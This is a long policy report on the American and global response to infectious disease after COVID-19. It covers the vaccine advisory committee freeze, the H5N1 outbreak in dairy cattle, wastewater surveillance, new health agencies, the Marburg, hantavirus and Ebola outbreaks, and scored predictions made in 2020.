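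Murphy's order restored the old recommendations but left nobody able to make new ones. The Justice Department complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the appeal hearing in October, one judge could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. But the administration shares responsibility for the freeze, because the order allowed Kennedy to appoint other members. By November he had only invited nominations, due by 31 December.

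In IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky said that because ACIP was unable to meet, it could not consider an extra early dose for infants during the measles outbreak. She said it also could not recommend Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, so private insurers did not have to cover it for people aged 50 to 64.

### The state alliances

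States and medical societies responded with their own vaccine recommendations. On 3 September 2025, the day Florida announced its plan to end mandates, California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance to make joint recommendations. Hawaii soon joined, and several north-eastern states formed a similar group. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood schedule in January 2026. These efforts gave doctors guidance independent of Kennedy's department, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one".

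An alliance can recommend a vaccine, but it cannot make the federal government buy doses or change federal insurance rules. As of December 2025, eight states required the insurers they regulate to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Those laws do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and such employers cover about two-thirds of Americans with job-based insurance.

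## Bird flu in US dairy cattle, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, four years after COVID-19 closed American schools, government scientists found H5N1 bird flu in Texas dairy cows. Nobody had seen the virus spread among cattle before. It had been killing poultry since the 1990s, and about half of the people known to have caught it worldwide had died.

The outbreak tested what the agencies had learned from COVID-19. The test was easy in one respect, because the virus did not spread from person to person and the agencies had time to act before a pandemic could begin. They also had influenza laboratories, an antiviral drug and, until 2025, a staffed White House pandemic office. The danger was that the virus would adapt to people, either by mutating as it multiplied in mammals or by swapping genes with a seasonal flu virus in someone who had caught both.

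### From one spillover to 22 states

Influenza viruses pick up mutations at a fairly steady rate, so geneticists can estimate when an outbreak began from how much its samples differ. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) traced the cattle outbreak to a single jump from another species and found that the virus then spread between states when farmers moved cows that did not look ill. *The emergence and molecular evolution of H5N1 influenza viruses* (2026) reports that the virus jumped from wild birds in late 2023 and then spread undetected for months.

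Milk production began falling for no obvious reason on farms in Texas, Kansas and New Mexico in late January 2024, according to *Comparison of Extraction Methods for the Detection of Avian Influenza Virus RNA*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirmed H5N1 on 25 March. A week later Texas reported that a dairy worker had caught the virus, with inflamed eyes as the only symptom.

On 24 April USDA ordered farmers to test milk-producing cows before moving them across state lines, and required laboratories to report positive results. The outbreak kept growing, from 190 farms in 13 states by mid-August to more than 800 in 16 states by 12 December, according to *mGem*, a review of how the virus spreads. USDA announced a national milk testing programme on 6 December.

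Human cases then became rare. CDC had counted 70 by late February 2025 and only one more by June 2026. It ended its emergency response at the start of July 2025 and merged its bird flu updates with routine influenza reporting, according to CDC's *A(H5) Bird Flu*. By the spring of 2026, milk tests suggested that 16 of the 19 affected states were free of the virus. But infections soon rose again in Idaho, Utah and Texas, and in October the virus reached dairies in Washington state for the first time.

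By late November 2026, USDA had recorded more than 1,200 infected herds in 22 states, at least 146 of them that year (Hassanein, *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds*, 2026). CDC had counted 75 human H5 infections since 2024, including three deaths (Anews, *4 recent H5 bird flu cases in US, CDC says*, 2026). About 45 of the 75 people had caught the virus from dairy herds, and most of the others from poultry. One of the dead was a dairy worker in Yakima County, Washington, who had other health conditions and died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings.

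### Five lessons from COVID-19

Five lessons from COVID-19 apply to an animal virus that has started infecting people. The scores are rough judgements of how well American agencies applied each one.

| Lesson | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test early and widely | National milk testing began more than eight months after USDA confirmed the outbreak | Poor in 2024, good since |
| Share sequences quickly, with dates and places | Raw data came out within weeks, but often without exact dates or states | Mixed |
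| Protect and test exposed workers | Few wore full protection, and monitoring depended on the state | Poor |
| Put one agency in charge | Authority stayed divided among federal and state departments | Poor |
| Have vaccines ready | A small human stockpile existed, but no approved cattle vaccine by November 2026 | Mixed |

### Testing the milk

Infected cows shed large amounts of virus in their milk, so testing one sample from a farm's storage tank can screen a whole herd, and testing one from a silo at a processing plant can screen many farms. According to *Screening of retail milk in Ontario*, several groups found traces of the virus in pasteurised milk from shops across the US in late April 2024, which suggested that far more herds were infected than farmers had reported. Pasteurisation inactivates the virus, so the milk was safe to drink.

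USDA's April order required testing only for cows about to cross a state line, which left out most cows. The department could have tested milk nationally with existing technology, but it waited until December to do so. That delay was the clearest failure of the response because it gave the virus time to reach hundreds more herds, most of them in California.

Farmers had good reasons not to look for the virus. Utah, for example, quarantines a dairy after a positive test and stops milk-producing cows from moving on or off it, except to slaughter. Most infected cows recover, so a farmer who did not report the infection might lose some milk but could still sell animals. USDA reduced this penalty by offering to pay for tests, veterinary care, protective equipment and lost milk, according to the Utah Department of Agriculture and Food's *Dairy HPAI Detected in Cache County* (2026). By July 2026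 some Utah dairies had lost more than the programmes would cover.

The milk-testing programme worked well once it was in place. In early 2025 it found new spillovers from wild birds in Nevada and Arizona, and USDA reported that cattle movements did not spread either one to other herds. It found another in December 2025, in a Wisconsin herd with no visible illness or fall in milk production, according to *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*. Testing only sick cows would have missed that case. Oregon's weekly testing found the state's first infected dairy in November 2026, and officials quarantined it.

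The outbreak in Washington State shows the limits of this approach. The state's animal disease laboratory ran more than 7,000 farm tests over two years, all negative until early October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Bird Flu Death Linked to Dairy Cows* (2026). Within about four weeks, 43 of the roughly 60 herds in the area had the virus. Hogvet51's *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review* (2026), a newsletter on livestock diseases, reports that USDA traced the virus to Idaho and thought cattle had probably carried it. If so, the rules on moving cattle had failed to stop an infected animal, and milk testing could only detect the infection afterwards.

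Older surveillance systems also helped detect the virus. CDC confirmed the Texas worker's infection a week after USDA announced the cattle outbreak, and routine influenza surveillance later found seven human cases that nobody had been looking for. Wastewater monitoring, which had expanded during COVID-19, detected H5 in Texas cities in the spring of 2024. The results showed officials where to investigate, but not whether the virus came from people, animals or discarded milk.

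### Sequences without dates

Knowing when viral samples were collected lets scientists use their genomes to estimate how fast the virus is spreading, and knowing where helps them work out which cattle shipments carried it. In April 2024 USDA released a large batch of raw genetic data, but many of the records gave only the country and the year.

USDA was also slow to turn raw data, which consist of millions of short fragments, into finished genomes. These reached the main public database an average of 41 days after the raw data, according to *Nextstrain automates real-time phylodynamic analysis of open data*. A laboratory at Scripps Research, a biomedical institute in California, wrote software to assemble the fragments and published the resulting genomes. Nextstrain, a public project that tracks how viruses evolve, then added them to its analysis. Outside scientists could avoid the 41-day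 delay this way, but they could not fill in missing dates or states.

The record is still better than in many outbreaks. USDA scientists published a genetic study within about six weeks of confirming the virus. It suggested as many as five introductions from cattle into poultry and two into domestic cats, according to CIDRAP's *USDA genome study sheds light on H5N1 avian flu spillover to cows*. Because USDA shared the raw data, researchers outside government could check the theory that the outbreak began with a single spillover into cattle.

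USDA's speed in reporting sequencing results has varied since then. After the Wisconsin detection in December 2025, it sequenced the virus in three days and announced the result two days later. It finished sequencing the virus from Washington on 8 October 2026, but its public update on the link to Idaho is dated 4 November, when the local epidemic was nearly over. State officials may have heard sooner. Human cases were also reported unevenly. The United States began notifying WHO of the Washington infections on 16 October, the day after the first positive test, even though it had left the organisation. CDC's public dashboard still did not show those infections in early November.

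### The workers

The best evidence on missed human infections comes from a blood survey by the CDC and two state health departments. Mellis, Coyle and colleagues (2024), in *Serologic Evidence of Recent Infection with Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5) Virus*, tested 115 people who worked on infected dairies in Michigan and Colorado between June and August 2024. They looked for antibodies, which remain in the blood after an infection has cleared. To avoid false positives, they required high results on two separate tests and checked that seasonal flu antibodies had not caused them.

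Eight of the 115 workers, or 7 per cent, had recently had the virus. Because the sample was small, the true share among similar workers could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 13.1 per cent. The participants were volunteers, so the figure cannot be generalized to all dairy workers. But in September 2024 the official count of people infected through dairy cattle was four for the whole country, half the number this survey found.

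Four of the eight workers with antibodies recalled no illness. The other four had typically fallen ill about five days before anyone detected the virus in their herd, so a health department that waited for a cow to test positive would have reached them too late. All eight had cleaned the milking parlour, where milk splashes and sprays, compared with 38 per cent of the workers without antibodies. None of the eight had worn a respirator. Across the whole group, 21 per cent had worn one and 37 per cent had worn safety goggles, which are hard to keep on in a hot, cramped parlour.

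Leonard, Harker and colleagues (2025), in *Notes from the Field*, also found missed infections among veterinarians. They tested 150 cattle vets and found antibodies in three, none of whom had noticed symptoms. One had treated cattle only in Georgia and South Carolina, where nobody had reported an infected herd. This suggests that, three months before national milk testing began, the virus had already spread further than officially reported.

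Officials found human cases when they screened exposed workers. In July 2024, Colorado sent multilingual teams to two poultry farms where workers were killing infected birds. The teams screened 663 people, tested the 109 who had symptoms, and found nine infections, all mild, according to *Cluster of Influenza A(H5) Cases Associated with Poultry Exposure at Two Facilities*. Nationally, officials had monitored at least 33,200 exposed people by September 2026 but tested only about 1,340 of them, according to ABC Color's *Alertan en EE.UU. de posible riesgo de transmisión de gripe aviar* (2026).

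Testing offers a dairy worker little personal benefit because the illness is usually mild, and a positive result can mean staying at home without pay. Many dairy workers are immigrants, and those without legal status have reason to avoid any official who asks for a name and address. During the Washington outbreak, the United Farm Workers union said that sick workers were going untested and feared retaliation involving immigration officers if they disobeyed their employers (Whiteside (2026), in *Union warns bird flu cases undercounted in Washington*). The union campaigns for better conditions and did not say how many sick workers went untested, but its claim is consistent with the antibody results.

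Monitoring also varies by state. Yakima County enrolled workers from affected dairies in a text-message system that asked about symptoms every day, and gave antiviral drugs to those who tested positive. Utah stopped actively monitoring workers. Under a 2025 agreement, the state's agriculture department would share information about infected farms only if health officials did not track the workers' health, according to ProPublica's *Bird Flu Is Raging on a Mink Farm*. Utah has reported no human cases, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because health officials agreed not to track workers' health. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, said the national picture of H5N1 was "the murkiest it's ever been", according to KSL's *Washington reports first US bird flu death of 2026* (2026).

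### Divided authority

USDA handled the cattle and CDC the human cases, though CDC normally needs a state's invitation to investigate. States split the work the same way between their own agriculture and health departments. OPPR, the White House pandemic office, worked on bird flu in 2024, but it could only coordinate these agencies. OPPR had its full staff during the long wait for milk testing, so its later loss of staff cannot explain that delay.

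A better explanation is that USDA, the department with the most power over cattle, also had the most reason to go easy on farmers. It supports farm incomes and exports as well as controlling animal disease, and it relies on farmers to report sick animals and let vets in. State agriculture departments are in the same position. Pamela Gomez Pinedo, an epidemiologist at Utah's health department, said that monitoring workers had made farms unwilling to cooperate with agriculture officials. The deal that followed can be defended on those grounds, since it is better for health officials to know which farms have the virus than to know nothing. But it gave up the only reliable way to find mild human cases.

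Divided authority hampered the response when H5N1 infected a Utah mink farm in the summer of 2026. Mink are a particular worry because their airways resemble those of people. USDA said it did not regulate mink, and no federal rule covered sick ones. CDC officials spoke to the state health department but never to the state veterinarian, Amanda Price, who was running the response. Utah neither ordered a cull, as other countries have done, nor monitored the workers. Price said the policy would change "if we started seeing people actively dying from this". Erin Sorrell of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told ProPublica that nobody was leading a joint response to the animal and human risks.

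Federal staffing had also become less reliable. In February 2025 USDA fired employees in the network that oversees H5N1 testing laboratories, then hurried to rehire them, according to Real Vail's *Trump, DOGE cuts to public health set off alarms*. Washington's state veterinarian, Amber Itle, said that federal money paid for most of her office's work on bird flu.

### Vaccines for people and cows

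The US government had a human vaccine against H5 viruses because it had stockpiled ingredients for years. In 2024 it paid to have about 4.8 million doses put into vials, enough to protect 2.4 million people at two doses each. That was less than 1 per cent of the population but far more than the number who work with cattle and poultry. Officials chose not to offer these workers the vaccine. Finland began vaccinating fur and poultry workers that summer.

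Holding the doses back was defensible while infections were mild, since even rare side effects might have outweighed the benefit. The low use of ordinary flu vaccine is harder to excuse. Only 18 per cent of the workers in the antibody survey had received it for the previous season. The seasonal vaccine does not protect against H5N1, but it makes a worker less likely to have both viruses at once, when the two could swap genes. In a full pandemic the country would need hundreds of millions of doses, and HHS had cancelled Moderna's contract for the vaccine that manufacturers could have produced fastest.

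Cattle still had no approved vaccine in November 2026, more than two and a half years after USDA confirmed the outbreak. Several candidates were in field trials or awaiting emergency approval. On 6 November associations of state agriculture and animal health officials urged USDA to set up a voluntary vaccination programme, warning that the virus could become permanent in American herds. Vaccination can hide infections, and trading partners may refuse animal products from countries that use it. But the longer the virus circulates in cattle, the more often it will spread to poultry farms, where farmers must kill the whole flock if a single bird is infected.

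### The case for restraint

The response may have been reasonable overall despite its low scores. Most infected people had sore eyes or a mild respiratory illness, and the Center for Health Security (2026) found that hospital stays were more common after contact with poultry than with cattle. Three of the 75 people with confirmed infections died (4 per cent), but the true death rate is probably much lower, because the antibody surveys imply that many mild infections went uncounted. In November 2026 WHO still rated the risk as low for the general public and low to moderate for people exposed at work. Slaughtering infected dairy herds would have ruined many farmers to stop a virus that most cows survive. After COVID-19, officials also had reason to avoid heavy restrictions that later turned out to be unnecessary.

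However, the illness was mild and did not spread between people because of the virus's biology, and officials did little to cause either outcome. They could not have counted on either in April 2024, when they had one mild case in a dairy worker and a long record of deaths from related viruses. The most useful measures they delayed or neglected were also among the cheapest, and none would have required closing schools or killing herds. These measures included sampling milk silos, recording the date and state of each viral sequence, and paying workers to stay at home after a positive test.

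## What was built after COVID-19 and still works

American laboratories could find H5 in the sewage of Texas cities in 2024 because they had spent the previous four years looking for the coronavirus there. Wastewater surveillance is one of several capacities that governments created or greatly enlarged after 2020 and were still using in late 2026. Others include national disease agencies, sequencing laboratories in Africa and a vaccine technology that manufacturers can adapt within weeks. These capacities are the strongest evidence that people learned something from COVID-19. Recent outbreaks of Marburg virus, hantavirus and Ebola have tested some of them.

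### Wastewater surveillance

People infected with the coronavirus, influenza and many other viruses shed viral genetic material into the sewers, whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor. Laboratories can measure this material in samples of sewage. A single scoop would reflect only a few minutes of flushing, so an automatic sampler usually draws small amounts over 24 hours, taking more when the flow is heavier. Eighteen of the 19 Swedish treatment plants in *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning* collected one such sample every Monday.

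The virus is very dilute, so technicians concentrate it, for example with particles that bind to it or with a very fine filter. They may also add a known amount of a similar virus, such as a cattle coronavirus, to check how much is lost in the process. They then extract the genetic material, convert any RNA to DNA, and use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy one chosen stretch repeatedly. The more virus the sample contained, the fewer rounds of copying it takes to produce a detectable signal. PCR finds only sequences that somebody has designed a test for, so it cannot reveal an unknown virus.

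Next comes normalisation, which corrects the result for rain and for the number of people using the sewers. The simplest version is:

viral load per person = concentration × daily flow ÷ population

Suppose a plant serves 100,000 people, receives 20 million litres a day and measures 50,000 copies of a viral gene per litre. The load is 10 million copies per person per day. If rain doubles the flow, the concentration falls to 25,000 copies per litre but the load stays the same.

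When analysts do not know the wastewater flow, they can measure the coronavirus relative to a marker of human waste. Analysts at the 2024 Democratic convention in Chicago used pepper mild mottle virus, a harmless plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers, according to *Wastewater-based epidemiology to enhance public health preparedness and response during large-scale events*. This adjustment can weaken the correlation between wastewater results and clinical cases. *Consistent trends from different methods for monitoring SARS-CoV-2 in urban wastewater* found that in Alberta, the correlation for one laboratory method was 0.82 before the adjustment and 0.56 after it. For a second method, which recovered far more of the pepper virus, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.81.

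Officials then look at the trend over several weeks. They cannot reliably estimate the number of infected people from the viral load, because some strains cause more shedding than others and genetic material breaks down in the sewer. But a rise in the load often comes days or weeks before a rise in clinical cases, according to *Near‐Source Wastewater Surveillance of SARS‐CoV‐2, Influenza A, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus*. A laboratory that takes a week to report results can use up most of that lead time.

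Scientists had looked for polio in sewage for decades, but COVID-19 made the method routine. In Sweden, the 19 sewage plants monitored served 43 per cent of the population. In the United States, CDC launched a national system in September 2020, and by 2025 it covered roughly 40 per cent of Americans. The European Union wrote health surveillance of wastewater into its 2024 directive on sewage treatment, so monitoring there no longer depends only on pandemic budgets. The American system is less secure because it expanded with emergency money. The president's budget for 2026 proposed cutting its funding from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Congress rejected most of the cuts he proposed to CDC that year, but the sampling sites still depend on annual funding.

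### New and upgraded agencies

Several governments also created permanent bodies or gave existing ones more power, and WHO opened new centres of its own.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | An occasion of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency | Amended government organisation law, 2020 | Fell by more than half from 2023 to 2025 as vaccine purchases shrank | COVID-19 vaccination from February 2021 |
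| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority | European Commission decision, 2021 | €6 billion planned for 2022–27; one of its main sources later lost €1 billion | Bird flu vaccine contract, 2024 |
| Japan Institute for Health Security | Act of 2023, in force April 2025 | Too new to show a trend | Tracking the 2025 whooping cough epidemic |
| Australian Centre for Disease Control | Act of 2025, in force January 2026 | A$251.7 million over four years, then permanent funding | Bird flu preparations, in its interim form |
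| Africa CDC | African Union statute; autonomous since 2022 | Heavily dependent on donors | Mpox in 2024, Ebola in 2026 |
| WHO pandemic intelligence hub, Berlin | Agreement with Germany, 2021 | Voluntary, initially about $100 million from Germany | Scanning public reports for signs of outbreaks |
| WHO BioHub, Switzerland | Agreement with Switzerland, 2021 | Voluntary | Sharing samples of coronavirus variants |
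| WHO mRNA programme, Cape Town | Partnership with manufacturers, 2021 | Voluntary | Reproducing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, 2022 |

South Korea's agency was a centre inside the health ministry until the 2020 law gave it control of its own budget and appointments, and its staff grew by about 40 per cent. Japan merged its national infectious disease laboratory with a large research hospital, so the scientists who study a new virus and the doctors who treat the first patients work for the same employer. HERA buys and stockpiles medical countermeasures. In June 2024 it arranged a contract for up to 665,000 doses of a vaccine against bird flu viruses, and the first shipment went to Finland for its fur and poultry workers.

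The Australian law passed more than five years after the pandemic began, long after public alarm had faded. Labor had promised the agency in 2020 while in opposition, won the 2022 election, and ran an interim version inside the health department before asking parliament to make it independent. A reform can therefore pass after the alarm has faded if a party has committed to it and then takes power.

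These bodies are not equally secure. The Australian and Japanese governments would need their parliaments' approval to abolish theirs. HERA is a department of the European Commission, which created it by its own decision and could reorganise it the same way. WHO's three centres depend on donors. The mRNA programme, which trains manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, has the additional difficulty that their factories also need products to sell in years without a pandemic.

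### An indoor air standard

COVID-19 spread mainly through shared indoor air, yet most building rules set ventilation rates to keep people comfortable and limit smells. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, the first American standard for controlling airborne infection in ordinary buildings. It sets a rate of "equivalent clean airflow" for each person in a room. Outdoor air counts towards the total, as does indoor air cleaned by filters or ultraviolet light.

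The standard specifies 20 litres of clean air per second per person in a classroom during periods of high infection risk. A class of 25 needs 500 litres per second. If ordinary ventilation supplies 175, the school can make up the other 325 with portable filters, without rebuilding its ducts. The owner plans this "infection risk management mode" in advance and switches it on during an outbreak.

ASHRAE wrote the standard in about six months, and it almost certainly would not exist without COVID-19. But it is voluntary unless a building code or contract requires it, and it does not help a school that never buys the filters. No new airborne pandemic has tested the buildings that follow it.

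### Sequencing in Africa

In 2019 only seven of the African Union's 55 member states had modern sequencing equipment in their public health laboratories. Africa CDC and its donors began a $100 million programme in October 2020, and within about four years more than thirty countries could sequence genomes. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant in November 2021 and announced it within days. Many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, which gave other countries a reason to report more slowly next time.

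Laboratories in Kinshasa and Kampala used this capacity in May 2026, when Ebola appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. They analysed samples from 22 patients and found that the virus had jumped to people from an animal, not from a survivor of an earlier outbreak. The mutations also suggested it had been spreading since January or February, months before anyone reported it, according to ERR's Estonian-language report on the research, *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*.

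### Marburg in Rwanda

Marburg virus is a relative of Ebola that had killed between 24 and 90 per cent of patients in earlier outbreaks. Rwanda confirmed its first Marburg outbreak on 27 September 2024, and health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine in a trial nine days later. The outbreak ended in December with 66 cases and 15 deaths, a fatality rate of 23 per cent.

The vaccine may not explain the low death rate. Doctors gave it to 1,710 frontline workers and contacts, but nobody measured its effect on transmission, according to *Targeted Medical Interventions for the Prevention and Treatment of Viral Hemorrhagic Fever*. Three of the 52 patients who received the antiviral remdesivir died, compared with 12 of the 14 who did not receive it. The gap surely exaggerates the drug's benefit, because the researchers did not adjust for how ill the patients were and some may have died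 before they could be treated. Most of the patients were health workers, with a median age of 31.5, who were probably healthier to begin with than the average Marburg patient. *Increasing Occurrence of Marburg Virus Outbreaks in Africa* credits intensive care, including mechanical ventilation, for the low death rate.

Much of this capacity predated COVID-19. *Achievements and Challenges in Therapy and Vaccines Development of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers* explains that the US National Institutes of Health and the drug company GSK originally developed the vaccine, and that the nonprofit Sabin Vaccine Institute later took it over. Rwanda could also call on graduates of a field epidemiology training programme. *The role of Rwanda Field Epidemiology and Laboratory Training Program graduates* (Ruseesa, Hagabimana and colleagues, 2025) describes their part in the response. COVID-19's contribution is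 clearer in remdesivir, which regulators first licensed to treat that disease.

Uganda was even faster. It declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, and a vaccine trial began four days later, according to Diario Correo's *Ébola en Uganda*. An outbreak of the same virus in 2022 had ended before researchers could start a trial. They kept doses in the country for the next outbreak, so in this case a smaller outbreak did act as a warning shot.

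### The hantavirus ship

The cruise ship MV Hondius left Argentina on 1 April 2026 with a passenger who had probably already caught Andes virus, a hantavirus that occasionally spreads between people. The first death came on 11 April, but Britain did not notify WHO of the outbreak until 2 May. By then some passengers had left the ship at Saint Helena and flown home (Homeland Security News Wire, *Hantavirus at Sea*, 2026).

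The response after that was quick. WHO informed 12 countries whose citizens had left the ship early (Donmez, 2026, *WHO says hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship not expected to trigger large*). Laboratories compared the viral genomes and found them nearly identical, which supported the idea that the virus had spread on board. Special flights took the remaining passengers home from the Canary Islands, and local health authorities followed every identified contact for 42 days. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) reports 13 cases, 12 of them confirmed by laboratories, with three deaths and no further infections among the contacts.

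Andes virus spreads poorly between people, so the outbreak might well have ended even with a slower response. The reporting channel Britain used came from the 2005 health regulations, which were prompted by SARS. But health departments had traced contacts and supervised quarantine on a huge scale during COVID-19, only a few years earlier, and that experience probably helped.

### Ebola in 2026

The Ebola epidemic in the Congo was a much harder test. The first documented cases date from mid-April. On 30 April, a laboratory in the regional city of Bunia tested samples with GeneXpert, the automated machine at the centre of the country's Ebola surveillance. The results were negative because the machine's Ebola test could not detect the Bundibugyo species, according to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). Two later samples took 7 to 11 days to reach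 Kinshasa, where scientists identified the virus on 14 May. allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) adds that some residents blamed the deaths on a mystical illness, and that the charity Oxfam said aid cuts had weakened surveillance.

Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, argues that there was no system to deploy the available science. Researchers had known about the virus for nearly two decades, and suitable tests existed. She concludes that if health authorities struggle to deploy tests for a known virus, they are unlikely to do better with a new one.

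Once governments recognised the outbreak, Africa CDC acted within days. Its statute lets it lead when an outbreak affects more than one member state. On 16 May, the day after the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks, it brought together more than 130 officials, donors and drug company representatives, according to Africa CDC's *Ebola Response* (2026). It soon declared a continental emergency and set up a joint command team with WHO, modelled on the mpox and cholera responses. By mid-November, more than two dozen laboratories could test for the virus, up from two, and responders had brought most of the early centres of infection under control.

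The epidemic nevertheless continued to grow. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by UN agencies and Africa CDC. Armed conflict kept health teams away from some communities, and late pay slowed the work elsewhere.

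Vaccine development had improved since 2020 in some ways but not in others. Oxford researchers adapted the technology behind the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine to make a Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine, which went from concept to clinic in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The Serum Institute of India, which had mass-produced the COVID-19 vaccine, made about 620,000 doses of the new vaccine in two weeks. CEPI funded the work.

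| Outbreak | Doses ready beforehand | Time from declaration to first vaccination in a trial in the affected country |
|---|---|---|
| Marburg, Rwanda, 2024 | Yes | 9 days |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Yes | 4 days |
| Bundibugyo virus, Congo, 2026 | None made for this virus | About 5 months for a vaccine against a related virus; 199 days for the Oxford vaccine |

CEPI predates COVID-19, but it adopted its 100-day goal in 2021 because of the pandemic. The hundredth day after the Bundibugyo declaration fell on 23 August, when the Oxford vaccine was still in its first human trial. In 2020, Oxford began a large trial of its COVID-19 vaccine about 140 days after scientists released the virus's genome. The comparison is a little unfair, because that trial took place in Britain and the Ebola trial had to start in a conflict zone. But the early safety trials, approvals and preparations in the Congo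 took longer than manufacturing the 620,000 doses, which had been made by mid-July. Researchers can do much of that slower work before an outbreak, as they did in Uganda.

### Daily use and its limits

The capacities that held up best were the ones people used every week. Sewage laboratories also look for influenza, and at the 2024 party conventions they tested for hepatitis A and *Salmonella*. Field epidemiologists investigate routine outbreaks, intensive care units treat accident victims, and the Serum Institute sells childhood vaccines. This work keeps staff in practice and gives somebody a reason to object when a government proposes cuts.

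Fewer people defend capacity used mainly in emergencies, such as HERA's reserve contracts, WHO's BioHub and the special mode in the air standard. The National Institutes of Health launched a research network in 2020 to find animal viruses that might infect people, but the administration ended the network's funding in 2025, The Straits Times reported.

A tool in daily use may not suit the next threat. GeneXpert machines are common in African laboratories because they diagnose tuberculosis every day, which kept the machines working and the technicians trained. But their Ebola test detected only the species that the Congo had usually faced. A South Korean company's machine could detect the rarer Bundibugyo species, but few were available when the outbreak began. Governments still have to pay for some things that nobody needs in a normal year, including tests for rare relatives of familiar viruses.

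### How much was already planned

COVID-19 clearly caused some of these changes. Without it, HERA and Standard 241 probably wouldn't exist, and the Oxford vaccine technology probably wouldn't have been proven in billions of doses. The pandemic also turned wastewater testing from a specialist method into a national service and greatly accelerated sequencing in Africa.

In other cases the pandemic completed work that had started earlier. South Korea had been strengthening its disease agency since an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. For decades, Australian doctors had asked for a national centre, and Africa CDC had opened in 2017 in response to the West African Ebola epidemic. This matches Kingdon's account, in which a crisis helps most when specialists already have a proposal. The earlier work also makes COVID-19's contribution hard to measure, since some of these reforms might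 have passed later anyway.

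## Predictions made in 2020, scored

In the spring of 2020 many commentators predicted what the pandemic would permanently change. People who put their hope in warning shots predict that enough harm will produce lasting protection, and these commentators were applying or rejecting that idea during the disaster itself. The optimists did badly on the whole, but researchers who tested experts more systematically found that almost everyone was poor at predicting how the pandemic would change society.

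### How the predictions were chosen

On 19 March 2020 Politico's *Coronavirus will change the world permanently* presented forecasts from more than 30 scholars, writers and campaigners, most of them American. The Italian technologist Leo (2020) condensed them, under the same title, into a list that included partly restored trust in scientists, a stronger role for government and large public investment in health. On 20 March *Foreign Policy* published *How the World Will Look After the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Allen, Burns and colleagues, 2020), in which 12 specialists in world affairs took a gloomier view. On 25 March *The Atlantic* published a long article by the science journalist Ed Yong, which Nieman Storyboard's *Can deep reporting answer the ultimate coronavirus question* reprints with his comments.

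People worried about artificial intelligence also debated this question in an online discussion that spring. One participant defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of half the people who doubt a danger. Another thought that, by this definition, COVID-19 would probably not be a warning shot for pandemics that could threaten humanity's survival. The first replied that it was too early to say. He expected that if the disease killed millions, the incompetence behind those deaths would be obvious and most people would support more money for preparedness, even if they had been indifferent before.

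The table omits official bodies because they mostly issued warnings and recommendations, not predictions. In September 2020 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board said that the next pandemic would do even more damage if governments failed to learn from COVID-19, which nobody can check yet. That December WHO Director-General Tedros urged governments to break a cycle of panic and neglect, but he did not say whether they would.

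Each prediction in the table has a date and an identifiable source, concerns preparedness or something it depends on, and is specific enough to compare with events. Magazine editors had asked writers to predict big changes at a moment of great fear, which favours bold claims over dull ones. Requiring a definite claim also excludes the most cautious writers, such as Tom Nichols, who wrote a book on hostility to experts. He said only that the crisis "may" make Americans more serious about government, a claim that could hardly fail. Two writers appear twice, so the 12 predictions are not independent, and anyone choosing them in 2026 already knows which ones turned out to be interesting. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how often experts are right.

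### The scores

Earlier sections on the White House pandemic office, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, the political reaction and the capacities that still work describe most of these outcomes in more detail.

| Who | When | Claim | Test | Outcome by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonja Trauss, housing campaigner | 19 March 2020 | Respect for public health expertise "at least partially restored" for 35 years or more | Trust in medical experts | Americans with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 to 40.1 per cent by January 2024 | Failed |
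| Eric Klinenberg, sociologist | 19 March 2020 | "Substantial new investments in public goods", especially health | US health agency budgets after the emergency | CDC's budget was level in 2026, and HHS tried to take back $11.4 billion in grants | Failed |
| Steph Sterling, Roosevelt Institute | 19 March 2020 | Government would replace market incentives in making medicines | Public development and manufacture become normal | Companies still do most of it, and BARDA began winding down its mRNA vaccine projects | Failed |
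| Lilliana Mason, political scientist | 19 March 2020 | "A rebirth of the patriotic honor of working for the government" | Federal health staffing | CDC had lost about 28 per cent of its staff by May 2026 | Failed |
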